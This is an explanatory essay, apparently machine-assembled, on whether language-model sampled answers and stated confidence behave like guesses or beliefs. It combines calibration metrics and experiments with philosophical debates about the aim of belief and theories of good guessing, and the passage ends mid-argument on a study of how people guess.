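# Guessing and Believing in Language Models: Do Answers and Stated Confidence Track Evidence?

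## Guesses, credences, sampled answers and stated confidence

A guess is an answer that someone gives to a question, normally without being certain of it, aiming to answer correctly. A belief is the state of taking something to be true. Philosophers disagree about whether belief has an aim and how strong it has to be, and many prefer to talk about credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. A sensible guess can be an answer that the guesser thinks is probably wrong, as when a quiz contestant has a credence of 0.4 in one name and 0.3 in each of two others, and gives the first. Some philosophers argue that people guess for a purpose, which they can weigh against other purposes, while belief responds only to evidence.

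Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to place in this scheme. A model computes probabilities and draws its answer from them at random, and if a user asks how sure it is, it will write a number. The questions are whether the drawn answer behaves like a guess, whether the number behaves like a credence, and whether either depends on evidence as a belief should. Philosophers dispute whether a model has credences at all, but the measurements described below require only answers, numbers and a record of which answers were right.

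### From a question to an answer

A language model processes a question such as "What is the capital of France?" as a string of tokens, which are chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, the program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities for the longer text, and draws again (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

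Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, assign made-up probabilities to three answers to the question about France's capital, with 0.5 for "Paris", 0.4 for "It's Paris" and 0.1 for "London". The model draws the longer answer in more than one step, so the answer's probability is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "It's" has a probability of 0.4 and "Paris" is then almost certain, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.4.

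Each run gives one sampled answer. In one run out of ten that answer will be "London", and the word itself doesn't show that it was an unlikely draw. In a real example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

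The sampling temperature controls how closely the draws follow the computed probabilities. According to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, the program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 therefore changes nothing, and a lower one favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the three opening tokens in the French example would have probabilities of about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. "London" would rarely appear in the samples, although the model would be the same. Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) had to use the provider's default for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 because the service rejected any other value.

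The probabilities also depend on the stage of training. Developers first train a base model only to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), post-training methods include further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. A base model's probabilities are estimates of how a document would continue. After post-training, they also reflect what the developers rewarded, so it matters which kind of model a study used.

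### Several confidences for one answer

Researchers have at least three ways of getting a confidence out of all this, and the three can disagree about the same answer.

The slowest method is to ask the same question many times and count how often each distinct answer comes up. These frequencies are the model's answer distribution, and the share of the most common answer can serve as a measure of confidence. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asking models each question 100 times at temperature 1. Counting requires deciding when two answers are the same. Wei and colleagues matched text strings, which in the French example would count "Paris" at 0.5 and "It's Paris" at 0.4 as separate answers. Kuhn and colleagues group answers by meaning, which gives Paris 0.9. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens,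 Calibrated on Concepts*, also count meanings, after using another language model to reduce each response to a short standard answer.

Token-probability confidence needs no repeated sampling, since it is the probability that the model's output layer gives to the chosen answer. For "Paris" it is 0.5. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities, so each added token can only lower it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, correct for length with a common remedy, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. On the French figures, this gives "It's Paris" a score of about 0.63, higher than "Paris", although "It's Paris" is the less likely string. This is a reason to be wary of reading such a score as the probability that the answer is right. The score also depends heavily on the preceding text. When Kim and Kang held the answers of five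 open models fixed and changed only the text before them, the average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

Stated confidence is whatever the model writes when asked how sure it is. Kim and Kang ask the model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model its own earlier answer and had it choose among ten verbal classes running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, point out an ambiguity that arises because the reply is itself generated text. When a model writes that it is 80 percent confident, its confidence could be taken as that number or as the probability with which the model wrote that number. The number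 also may or may not come from introspective access, meaning a way of learning about one's own states that an outside observer with the same data does not have.

For the French question, a model might well write that it is 99 percent confident. The answer Paris would then have a confidence of 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99, depending on which signal is measured, and none of the measurements would be mistaken. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reasonably ask that every evaluation state which signal it tests.

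A model can also abstain, for example by writing "I don't know". Whether abstaining is better than answering depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the chance of being right is *c*, answering scores *c* − (1 − *c*)*k* on average, which is more than zero when *c* is above *k*/(1 + *k*), the answer threshold. Wei and colleagues discuss a penalty of 9 points, which puts the threshold at 0.9. Without a penalty the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess scores no worse than abstaining.

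### What "tracking evidence" can mean

A model's evidence on a question is the text it was trained on and the prompt. Saying that its confidence tracks this evidence could mean that the confidence is calibrated, that it discriminates between right and wrong answers, or that it responds to changes in the evidence. Calibration and discrimination compare confidence with the truth, and involve evidence only to the extent that better evidence leads to more right answers.

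Calibration is how well confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If it is perfect, 70 percent of the answers given 70 percent confidence are right. It is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and zero is the best possible score. The choice of bins can change the result considerably. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten for the same confidence measure on the same 842 items.

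Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so lowering them all by 0.2 would leave it unchanged but could make calibration much better or much worse.

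The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model reports *r*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)². The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *q*. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, a model with a 0.6 chance of being right would get the best expected score by reporting a confidence of 1.

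### Ten questions

If a model states 90 percent confidence in each of ten answers and six are right, its calibration gap is 0.90 − 0.60, or 0.30. The squared error is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one. These errors add up to 3.30, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.33.

If another model gives the same ten answers but states 60 percent confidence each time, the gap is zero and the Brier score falls to 0.24. But every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user identify the four wrong answers.

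Another model might write 80 percent on five of the questions and get four right, and write 40 percent on the other five and get two right. It would be just as well calibrated, but its confidence would also give some information about which answers are more likely to be right.

| What the model writes | Calibration gap (ECE) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 percent | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
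| Always 60 percent | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80 percent on five, 40 percent on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Ghosh and colleagues use a decomposition from weather forecasting that explains the Brier column. The score equals reliability (the squared calibration gap) minus resolution (how far the success rates at different confidence levels spread around the overall rate) plus uncertainty, which depends only on the overall rate. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row. Always writing 90 percent adds 0.09 for poor reliability, and the mixture of 80 and 40 percent subtracts 0.04 for resolution.

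Their data on small Qwen2.5 models, which were right on about 28 percent of the items, showed something close to the always-60-percent model. After recalibration, stated confidence had only half the resolution of agreement among sampled answers (0.032 against 0.064) because it stayed close to the overall success rate. But its ECE was lower (0.037 against 0.070), so by ECE alone it would have looked like the better signal.

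Brier scores do not compare well across question sets. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) notes that picking at random among four options and reporting 25 percent each time has an expected score of 0.1875. That beats every row of the table because random picks are wrong three times in four, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, against 0.24 in the table.

### When the evidence changes

Confidence in an answer is responsive to evidence if it moves by the right amount when someone adds or removes relevant evidence. Testing this requires at least two versions of the same question. The figures in the table can't show whether confidence would change with the evidence, because each model was asked each question only once, with one fixed prompt.

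A closely related quantity is a model's confidence, before it answers, that its answer will be right. Li and colleagues require this confidence to change between two versions of a question by exactly as much as the model's chance of answering correctly, which they estimate from ten sampled answers per version. They also prove that calibration does not guarantee this. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time without a certain document and always with it. A confidence of 0.6 in both versions is calibrated, because 0.6 is the average of 0.2 and 1.0, but the confidence should be 0.8 higher with the document than without it.

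One of their cases concerns a two-day-old boy who is vomiting bile and has not passed stool since birth. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Given only the history, the model Qwen3.5-9B named the disease in two of ten samples. Its confidence, measured as the probability it gave to answering now over seeking more information, was 0.96. When it was also given an X-ray that suggested an obstruction, it was right in four of ten samples and its confidence was 0.99. With the biopsy added, which confirms the diagnosis, all ten samples were right and confidence was 1.00. Confidence rose each time the success rate did, so the model would pass a test that checked only the direction of change. But over the whole sequence, the success rate rose by 0.80 and confidence rose by 0.04.

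Li and colleagues summarise many such cases by correlating changes in confidence with changes in success. This measure has a similar limitation, because the correlation would still be perfect if confidence always moved a tenth as far as it should. It also matters whether confidence is judged against the chance that one fixed answer is right or the chance that the model's next answer is right. A biopsy result can make the next answer more likely to be right while counting heavily against the model's previous diagnosis.

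## The argument that guessing has an aim and belief does not

Asking whether a language model's answers are more like guesses or beliefs only makes sense if the two behave differently. Philosophers have developed one account of the difference in a long dispute about whether belief has an aim.

The dispute goes back to Bernard Williams, who wrote in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that belief aims at truth. He meant several things by this, including that "I believe it's raining" is a qualified way of asserting that it is raining. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, later philosophers used the phrase for a single feature that distinguishes belief from other attitudes. For example, it is a mistake to believe that snow is black, but not to imagine it.

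Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, lists three facts that philosophers hoped to explain in this way: correct beliefs are true, rational beliefs are supported by the evidence, and people cannot believe at will, although they can imagine or assume at will.

An aim would explain all of this. If belief aims at truth, a false belief is a failure because it misses that aim. Evidence indicates what is likely to be true, so a person who aims at truth has reason to follow it. And believing something at will would mean believing it without regard to its truth, so the state would lack the aim that makes it a belief. Philosophers who take the aim literally, as a goal of the believer or a function of the believer's mind, are called teleologists.

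### Owens's comparison with guessing

Owens argues that the explanation works for guessing but not for belief. Guessing has its own versions of the three facts, and they follow from an aim. A correct guess is a true one because the guesser is trying to give the true answer. Owens writes, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that "someone who does not intend to guess truly is not really guessing". For example, a quiz contestant who shouts out a silly answer to amuse the audience isn't guessing, so her answer doesn't count as a bad guess.

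Whether a guess is reasonable depends partly on evidence, which shows which answer is most likely to be true, and partly on what else the guesser wants. Owens holds that a guess is reasonable when making it, as a means of getting at the truth, maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Aims and Exclusivity*, quotes Owens's example of a quiz with $1 million at stake. The quizmaster asks whether the earth's population is greater than 7 billion, and the contestant has no evidence either way. The contestant ought to guess, because staying silent would certainly lose the money. Owens adds that guessing would be sensible even if the contestant had to give the population to within ten million and would probably be wrong.

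A guesser also decides when to stop looking for evidence. Suppose a contestant thinks that answer B has a 0.6 chance of being right. A right answer wins £100 and a wrong one wins nothing. She can guess now, or pay £20 for a clue that would raise her chance of being right to 0.7. Guessing now is worth 0.6 × £100, or £60, on average. Buying the clue is worth 0.7 × £100 − £20, or £50. She should guess now, even though the clue would make her more likely to be right. If the prize were £1,000, guessing now would be worth £600 and buying the clue £680, so she should buy it. Her evidence about B and her aim of answering truly are the same in both cases, so it is the size of the prize that determines whether she should buy the clue.

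Now suppose someone offers her £100 to believe that B is right. The offer gives her a reason to want the belief, and perhaps a reason to try to produce it in herself, for example through hypnosis. But the £100 has no bearing on whether B is right, and her evidence still supports B only to a degree of 0.6. She also cannot decide, as she can with a guess, that 0.6 is enough today and start believing B.

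Owens argues that a guesser weighs truth against money, time and effort and chooses when to guess, while a believer does neither. Owens concludes that believing is not something people do for a purpose. If so, a purpose cannot explain why false beliefs are incorrect or unsupported ones irrational.

Because wishes affect what people believe, Owens's defenders rely on a narrower claim about weighing, called exclusivity. When someone deliberates about whether to believe something, their reasons for believing it can only be considerations that they think bear on its truth. This is a claim about how people deliberate, rather than how they should, and it allows for influences that they don't acknowledge as reasons. Sullivan-Bissett mentions a husband who believes, against much evidence, that his wife is faithful, because he would be unhappy otherwise. His wish influences his belief, but he doesn't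 reason that she must be faithful because that would make him happy.

### Transparency and the teleologist's dilemma

The philosopher Nishi Shah reached a similar point in 2003 by considering how people ask themselves what to believe. Someone who wonders whether to believe that it will rain ends up asking whether it will rain, and looks at the forecast. Shah calls this transparency, meaning that the answer to whether something is true always settles whether to believe it. Guessing isn't transparent. The contestant can decide whether to guess B before she has settled whether B is right, and to decide well she needs to know the prize and the price of the clue.

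Shah used transparency to pose a dilemma for teleologists. People form some beliefs without deliberating, and wishes can influence those beliefs, as they do with the husband. When people deliberate, only evidence counts. A teleologist has to say how strong the aim at truth is. If it is weak enough to allow wishful thinking, it cannot explain why only evidence counts in deliberation. If it is strong enough to exclude wishes from deliberation, it should exclude them elsewhere too, and then there should be no wishful beliefs.

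Shah's own explanation is that the concept of belief includes the norm that a belief is correct only if it is true. Someone who asks whether to believe something is using that concept, and so considers only what bears on whether the thing is true. The norm doesn't guide people who form a belief without asking that question. The main objection is that the norm would have to automatically motivate anyone who recognised it, and norms don't usually work like that. Many people accept that they ought to exercise but don't. *Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman, 2005) combines the norm, which applies when people deliberate, with a teleological account in which an unconscious mechanism keeps beliefs loosely in line with the truth.

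### An act and a state

Shah and Velleman also answer Owens's point about control. Guessing is an act and belief is a state, and people don't control their states the way they control their acts. Someone can decide to lie down at noon but cannot decide to be tired then. The lack of control over belief therefore need not show that belief has no aim.

This is a fair point about timing, but it doesn't explain why a reward has no weight when people deliberate about what to believe. It also looks weaker when guessing is compared with judgment, which *A Simpler Model of Judgment* describes as the mental act that corresponds to the state of belief. If the only relevant difference were between acts and states, people should be able to judge as freely as they guess, but £100 doesn't help anyone to judge that B is right. *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment* cites a related observation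 by the philosopher Ernest Sosa that when evidence only weakly favours an answer, people are prepared to guess it but not to judge that it is true.

Vermaire (2024) goes further in *Judgment's aimless heart* and argues that the judgments people reach by inference couldn't rationally have truth as their aim. To do something for the sake of an aim, a person has to regard it as a means to that aim. For example, someone at an auction raises a hand to bid because they think raising a hand is a way of bidding.

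Vermaire applies this to Winifred, whom a friend has asked to buy gin. She recalls that it is Sunday and that the shops don't sell liquor on Sundays, and concludes that she can't buy gin today. If she drew this conclusion in order to believe something true, she must already have regarded believing it as a way to believe something true. But then, before drawing the conclusion, she had already accepted that she couldn't buy gin. Adding the missing thought as an earlier step in her reasoning doesn't help, because she must have reached it somehow, and the same problem arises there.

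This difficulty does not arise for guessing. Before the contestant says anything, she gives B a credence of 0.6, so she can see naming B as her best chance of being right. Although Vermaire's argument covers only full belief, not credences, it gives a reason to think that Owens's contrast between guessing and believing is about more than control.

### Deciding what to think about

In *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again* (2017), the philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen replies that people do weigh the aim of belief against other aims, but earlier, when they decide whether to take up a question. He describes a teacher who wonders whether to find out which of her pupils broke a window. She would like to know the truth but also to avoid scolding the culprit, and she may decide to leave the question alone. If she does take it up, she adopts an aim that makes everything except evidence irrelevant.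 Steglich-Petersen compares her to someone who has resolved to go to a restaurant if and only if it has had good reviews, and who then has only the reviews to consider.

Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2017), in *Another Defence of Owens's Exclusivity Objection to Beliefs Having Aims*, answer that the teacher is deciding whether to form a belief about the window, while Owens's claim was only about deciding whether to believe a particular thing, such as that a certain pupil broke it. They also point out that people can override ordinary conditional aims. In Steglich-Petersen's example, someone who aims to go to staff meetings only if there will be cake can learn that there is no cake and still go, because the meeting is important. But a teacher who finds no good evidence against a pupil can't go ahead and believe that the pupil is guilty.

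The rejoinder seems right about belief, but Steglich-Petersen has a point about inquiry. Vermaire makes the same distinction between belief and inquiry. A reporter meets a source, and a student tries to remember the quadratic formula, in order to find out the truth, and Vermaire accepts that these activities aim at truth. People can also drop them when they require too much time, effort or money. Payoffs can therefore legitimately affect beliefs by changing how much evidence a person collects. In the quiz, the £1,000 prize makes the clue worth buying, and the clue then changes the contestant's credence. To test whether payoffs affect belief directly, an experimenter has to change the payoffs while keeping the evidence the same.

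### Stakes and the amount of evidence

Conor McHugh rejects exclusivity and replaces it with a weaker principle, demandingness. Under this principle, nobody can deliberately form an outright belief on evidence they regard as insufficient, but when the evidence is sufficient, practical considerations can help determine whether they form the belief.

Sullivan-Bissett describes two of his cases. In one, you must cash a cheque by the end of the week. It is Friday, and going to the bank on Saturday would be easier. The bank has opened on Saturdays before, which would normally be enough for you to believe that it will open tomorrow. But banks do change their hours, and a mistake would be costly, so you withhold belief. In the other, a salesman has good but inconclusive evidence that a car model is reliable. He knows that he would sell it better if he believed it was reliable, so he puts the remote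 possibilities of error aside and believes it.

In Sullivan-Bissett's view, the stakes change how much evidence is enough. You need stronger evidence about the bank when a mistake would be expensive, but the expense is not among your reasons for withholding belief. McHugh had foreseen this answer and found it puzzling that a person would stop believing although their evidence hasn't changed, and be unable to acknowledge the practical consideration that made them stop. Sullivan-Bissett accepts that this happens. She also observes that McHugh's practical considerations never make up for missing evidence, whereas in Owens's quiz the prize makes it sensible to guess with no evidence. So even if McHugh is right, believing and guessing still differ greatly.

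On both accounts, whether someone outright believes something can depend on the stakes while the evidence stays the same, but their credence need not change. If your credence that the bank will open is 0.95, having a more important cheque to deposit may make 0.95 too low for belief, but it gives you no reason to lower your credence to 0.8. To test whether belief depends on payoffs, it is therefore better to measure credence than outright belief, which could shift with the stakes on either account.

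### Practical reasons for belief

Other philosophers hold that the benefits of a belief can be genuine reasons for having it. This conflicts with Owens less directly than it may seem, because their claim is about what people have reason to believe, while exclusivity is about which reasons can move them when they deliberate. The £100 offer could be a good reason for the contestant to believe that B is right, and she might still be unable to believe it for that reason.

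In *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* (2016), Reisner attacks the view that only evidence can give reasons for belief, partly with a numbers game. A scanner reads your belief about which number will appear next on a screen, and the screen then shows a number according to rules you know. If you believe that the next number will be a positive number *n*, the screen will show *n*/2 + 1. If you believe that it will be zero or a negative number *n*, the screen will show *n*/2 − 1. If you have no such belief, it will show 16.

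If you expect 28, the screen will show 15, so your belief is false and you know it. If you expect 15, it will show 8.5. Suspending judgment doesn't help, because you know that the screen will then show 16, and expecting 16 would make it show 9. Each time you revise your expectation to match the result, you halve its distance from 2 but never reach 2. But if you believe that the number will be 2, it will be 2, and the same is true of −2. Before you form either belief, you have no more evidence for one than for the other. Reisner concludes that you have a reason to believe each, and that evidence cannot be the only source of reasons.

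The game shows that evidence sometimes fails to settle what to believe, but not that people can believe for money, since the appeal of 2 and −2 is that either belief would be true. Reisner notes that the case is compatible with a looser view on which all reasons for belief concern truth, even if some aren't evidence.

*What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* gives a more ordinary case, in which a gravely ill person believes that she will recover, partly because she wants to and partly because she thinks optimism will help. She may bring herself to believe it by imagining herself healthy in the future, without getting any new evidence. The paper defends this belief as rationally permissible, although not ideal. Evidence still limits her, since she cannot rationally believe that she has already recovered. But this limit does not amount to an aim, just as someone who goes for a walk stays within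 the law without having legality as one of the walk's aims.

The paper therefore agrees with Owens that belief in general does not aim at truth, but it raises some doubt about exclusivity. Exclusivity can still explain the patient's case if the imagining changes how likely recovery seems to her. It would be hard to defend if she could think "believing this would do me good" and believe it for that reason, as the contestant can think "a guess might win me £100" and guess. *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (Holguín 2022) closes the gap between guessing and belief more radically, by holding that beliefs are themselves guesses.

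### Guessing and judging

Sosa draws the boundary differently in *Judgment and Agency* (2015), where he treats judgment as something people do with an aim. In his view, someone guessing and someone judging both aim to get the answer right, but the person judging also aims to get it right aptly, meaning through a sufficiently reliable competence of their own.

In *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing*, Carter explains the idea with a basketball player who shoots from the half-court line. Even if the ball goes in, the coach will complain about the choice of shot, unless the clock was about to run out. Similarly, a wild guess may be right, but the guesser's ability has little to do with it, and people rarely rely on wild guesses unless something forces them to answer.

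Sosa's main example is an eye exam. A patient reads down a chart whose letters get smaller line by line. At some point he begins to lose confidence, but he carries on because the test requires him to keep trying. On one of the lower lines, he is unsure whether he sees an E or an F. He gets every letter on that line right, year after year, without knowing it. Sosa says the patient is in effect guessing, and that his guesses are surprisingly reliable.

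Sosa credits the patient with a low grade of knowledge, one that does not even require belief, because his right answers come from a real ability to see the letters. But the patient lacks well-founded assurance that his eyesight is reliable at that size. Feeling more confident would not be enough, since therapy might make him surer of himself without giving him better grounds, and could even leave him worse off. If he learned about his record, he could judge what the letters were instead of having to guess.

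Carter thinks the patient lacks even this low grade of knowledge. His argument uses William James's idea that the desire for truth combines two competing desires, to have true beliefs and to avoid false ones. Someone who cared only about avoiding error would believe nothing. Someone who guesses gives more weight to getting the truth, and accepts more risk of error, than someone who forms a belief. The penalty *k* in the earlier scoring example quantifies this balance, since a higher penalty makes avoiding wrong answers more important.

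A patient who thinks he is guessing therefore thinks he is running a greater risk of error than knowledge allows. In Carter's view, this prevents him from knowing, however good his eyesight is. Carter compares two equally accurate chicken sexers, workers who can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how. One believes her verdicts and the other thinks she is guessing. Carter says that only the believer knows the sex of the chicks.

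Guesses also differ in how much the guesser has ruled out. Someone who guesses heads on a covered coin has ruled out nothing, which Carter calls a blind guess. The patient has ruled out a great deal, because he can probably tell that the letter isn't an I even though he can't tell an E from an F.

*A Simpler Model of Judgment* raises a different problem for the view that judging differs from guessing because only the judge aims to answer through competence. A theorist who makes an educated guess about a hard problem may well be trying to get it right through skill, and Sosa has conceded that some guessers aim at a degree of aptness. He then says that judges differ in being sufficiently confident both in the answer and in how they reached it. The paper replies that confidence is not an aim, since a person can be sure that their method is good while trying only to find the right answer. So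 if confidence separates judging from guessing, Sosa has not shown that the two have different aims.

The paper also questions whether the two kinds of confidence can differ in the way Sosa needs, because someone who doubts their method while using it will usually doubt the answer too. This seems right for most cases, and it makes the eye exam easier to describe. The patient doubts both his eyesight and his reading of the letter, and neither doubt matches his actual record. Whatever the correct theory of aims, a subject that judges has some idea of its own reliability, which the patient lacks.

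### Four marks to test for

These arguments suggest four observable marks. Neither Owens nor Sosa gives this list, and McHugh for one would want to qualify it. The marks wouldn't prove that something has beliefs. A thermometer's reading changes with the temperature and is unaffected by rewards, but nobody thinks that a thermometer believes anything. Failing a test wouldn't prove that something lacks beliefs either, since people have beliefs and are prone to wishful thinking. But researchers can use the marks to decide what to change in an experiment and to predict what should happen.

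**Belief moves with evidence.** If the contestant learns something that makes B more likely, her credence in B should rise by an appropriate amount.

**Belief does not change with payoffs.** If her evidence stays the same, her credence should be 0.6 whether the prize is £100 or £1,000. McHugh's cases show that this must be a test of her credence, because the stakes may affect whether she counts as believing outright. She must also be unable to collect more evidence when the prize goes up.

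**The decision to guess does depend on payoffs.** Suppose the contestant's credence should be 0.6 whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a 1-point penalty sets the threshold for answering at 0.5, so she should answer. A 3-point penalty raises the threshold to 0.75, so she should abstain. If a clue then raises her credence to 0.8, she should answer despite the larger penalty. Experimenters can give a language model the same choices and ask for its confidence each time to see whether its confidence changes too.

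A subject that judges has some sense of its own reliability, which Sosa's patient lacks. If he gave himself a 50 percent chance on each letter and got them all right, the gap between his confidence and his success rate would be 50 percentage points. If the optician then told him his record, his confidence in the small letters should rise, even though he would see them no more clearly.

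## Theories of good guessing, and the view that beliefs are guesses

The quiz contestant in Owens's argument has to give one name, so she does best to give the most likely one. Outside quizzes, people can hedge, for instance by guessing "B or C", and then it is less obvious what makes a guess good. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) study this in *Good Guesses* with the example of Latif, a student who has offers from four law schools. Of earlier students with the same choice, 38 percent went to Yale, 30 percent to Harvard, 20 percent to Stanford and 12 percent to New York University (NYU). Suppose these figures are your credences. Where do you guess Latif will go?

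### Which guesses sound right

"Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are natural guesses. "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" is acceptable too. So is "one of the four", at least as a private thought, since it doesn't go beyond what you are sure of. But "Harvard", "Yale or Stanford" and "not Yale" sound wrong.

Probability alone doesn't explain the pattern. "Yale" is a better guess than "not Yale", even though "Yale" has a 38 percent chance of being true and "not Yale" has a 62 percent chance. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard" (70 percent against 68), but it is a strange guess because it leaves out Harvard.

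Dorst and Mandelkern draw several rules from such cases, some of which come from Holguín. A guess may be improbable, as "Yale" is. Whether a guess is acceptable depends on the question. Someone who guesses "Yale" when asked where Latif will go should still answer "no" when asked whether he will go to Yale. A guess may not include a less likely answer while leaving out a more likely one. This rule, called filtering, excludes "Harvard", "Yale or Stanford" and "not Yale". Random sampling often breaks it, since a language model that gave the schools these probabilities and sampled its answers from them would answer "NYU" about 12 times in 100. The rules concern what it is rational to guess, and people may sometimes break them.

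### Truth against informativeness

Dorst and Mandelkern propose that guessers want their guess to be informative as well as true, because someone who cared only about being right would always guess "one of the four", which is certain to be true but useless. They measure informativeness by the share of possible answers that a guess rules out. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, a share of 0.75, and "Yale or Harvard" rules out half.

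In their model a false guess is worth nothing. A true guess is worth *J* raised to the power of the share ruled out, where *J* is a number of at least 1 that represents how much the guesser values informativeness. The expected value of a guess *p* is therefore

P(*p*) × *J*^(share of answers ruled out).

If *J* is 5, "Yale" is worth 0.38 × 5^0.75, or 1.27, and "Yale or Harvard" is worth 0.68 × 5^0.5, or 1.52. If *J* is 12, "Yale" is worth more, at 2.45 compared with 2.36 for "Yale or Harvard".

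| Guess | Chance of being true | Share ruled out | Value if *J* = 2 | Value if *J* = 5 | Value if *J* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.25 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"One of the four" is the best guess when *J* is below 1.67, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" when *J* is between 1.67 and 2.80, "Yale or Harvard" when it is between 2.80 and 10.25, and "Yale" when it is above 10.25. So each of the four acceptable guesses is best for some value of *J*.

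The unacceptable guesses are never best. "Harvard" rules out as many schools as "Yale" but is less likely to be true, so it is a worse guess whatever *J* is. "Not Yale" and "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" each rule out one school, but the first has a 62 percent chance of being true and the second 88 percent. The same reasoning works for any measure that ranks true guesses above false ones and otherwise depends only on how many answers a guess rules out. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) assumes even less. Its minimal account does without epistemic utility theory, which treats accuracy as a kind of utility to maximise, and is compatible with a variety of more specific models.

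Since *J* can take any value from 1 upwards, the theory rules out bad guesses but doesn't predict which good one a person will choose. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people tend to settle on a value of *J* that makes one guess clearly better than the others, and so avoid splitting a group of about equally likely answers. They call this clustering. For example, if Yale and Harvard each had a 40 percent chance and the other two schools 10 percent each, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" would sound bizarre, because "Yale, Harvard or NYU" would be exactly as good.

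### How people guess

All of this rests on the authors' own sense of which guesses sound odd, and not everyone shares it. Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, recalls a podcast on which two hosts discussed what a young baseball player would do the first time he batted in the major leagues. They seemed to agree about the probabilities. One host would only list them, while the other guessed that the player would walk, which was not the most likely outcome. Clarke understands why someone might think it a mistake to add any guess to the probabilities, but if guessing is reasonable, he doesn't see why the guess has to be the most likely outcome.

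He adds that bookmakers take bets on horses other than the favourite. That is weak evidence, because longer odds can make a less likely horse the better bet. More generally, he complains that philosophers who have studied probability may have unusual intuitions, and he asks for experiments.

Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, describes an experiment he ran with Neil Bramley and Chris Lucas. Participants saw a box of balls in four colours and guessed the colour of a ball drawn at random. They could name any number of colours. When the box held three balls of each colour, almost everyone named all four. When it held nine of one colour and one of each of the others, most people named only the common colour. When it held six balls of one colour, three of another, two of a third and one of the fourth, about half the participants named one colour and about half named two.

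The trade-off theory fits these results fairly well if *J* can change from box to box. By the formula, naming one colour in the six-three-two-one box requires a *J* above about 5.1, and naming all four colours in the equal box requires a *J* below about 3.2. Dorst and Mandelkern allow *J* to vary like this, though it makes their theory harder to refute.

For a box with five, three, three and one balls of four different colours, the trade-off theory predicted that most people would name two colours, but they mostly named one or three. *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) offers a rival theory that predicts this, in which a guess is a compressed description of all the probabilities. "Red or blue" conveys that red and blue are each more likely than the remaining colours, which is misleading if there are as many yellow balls as blue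 ones.

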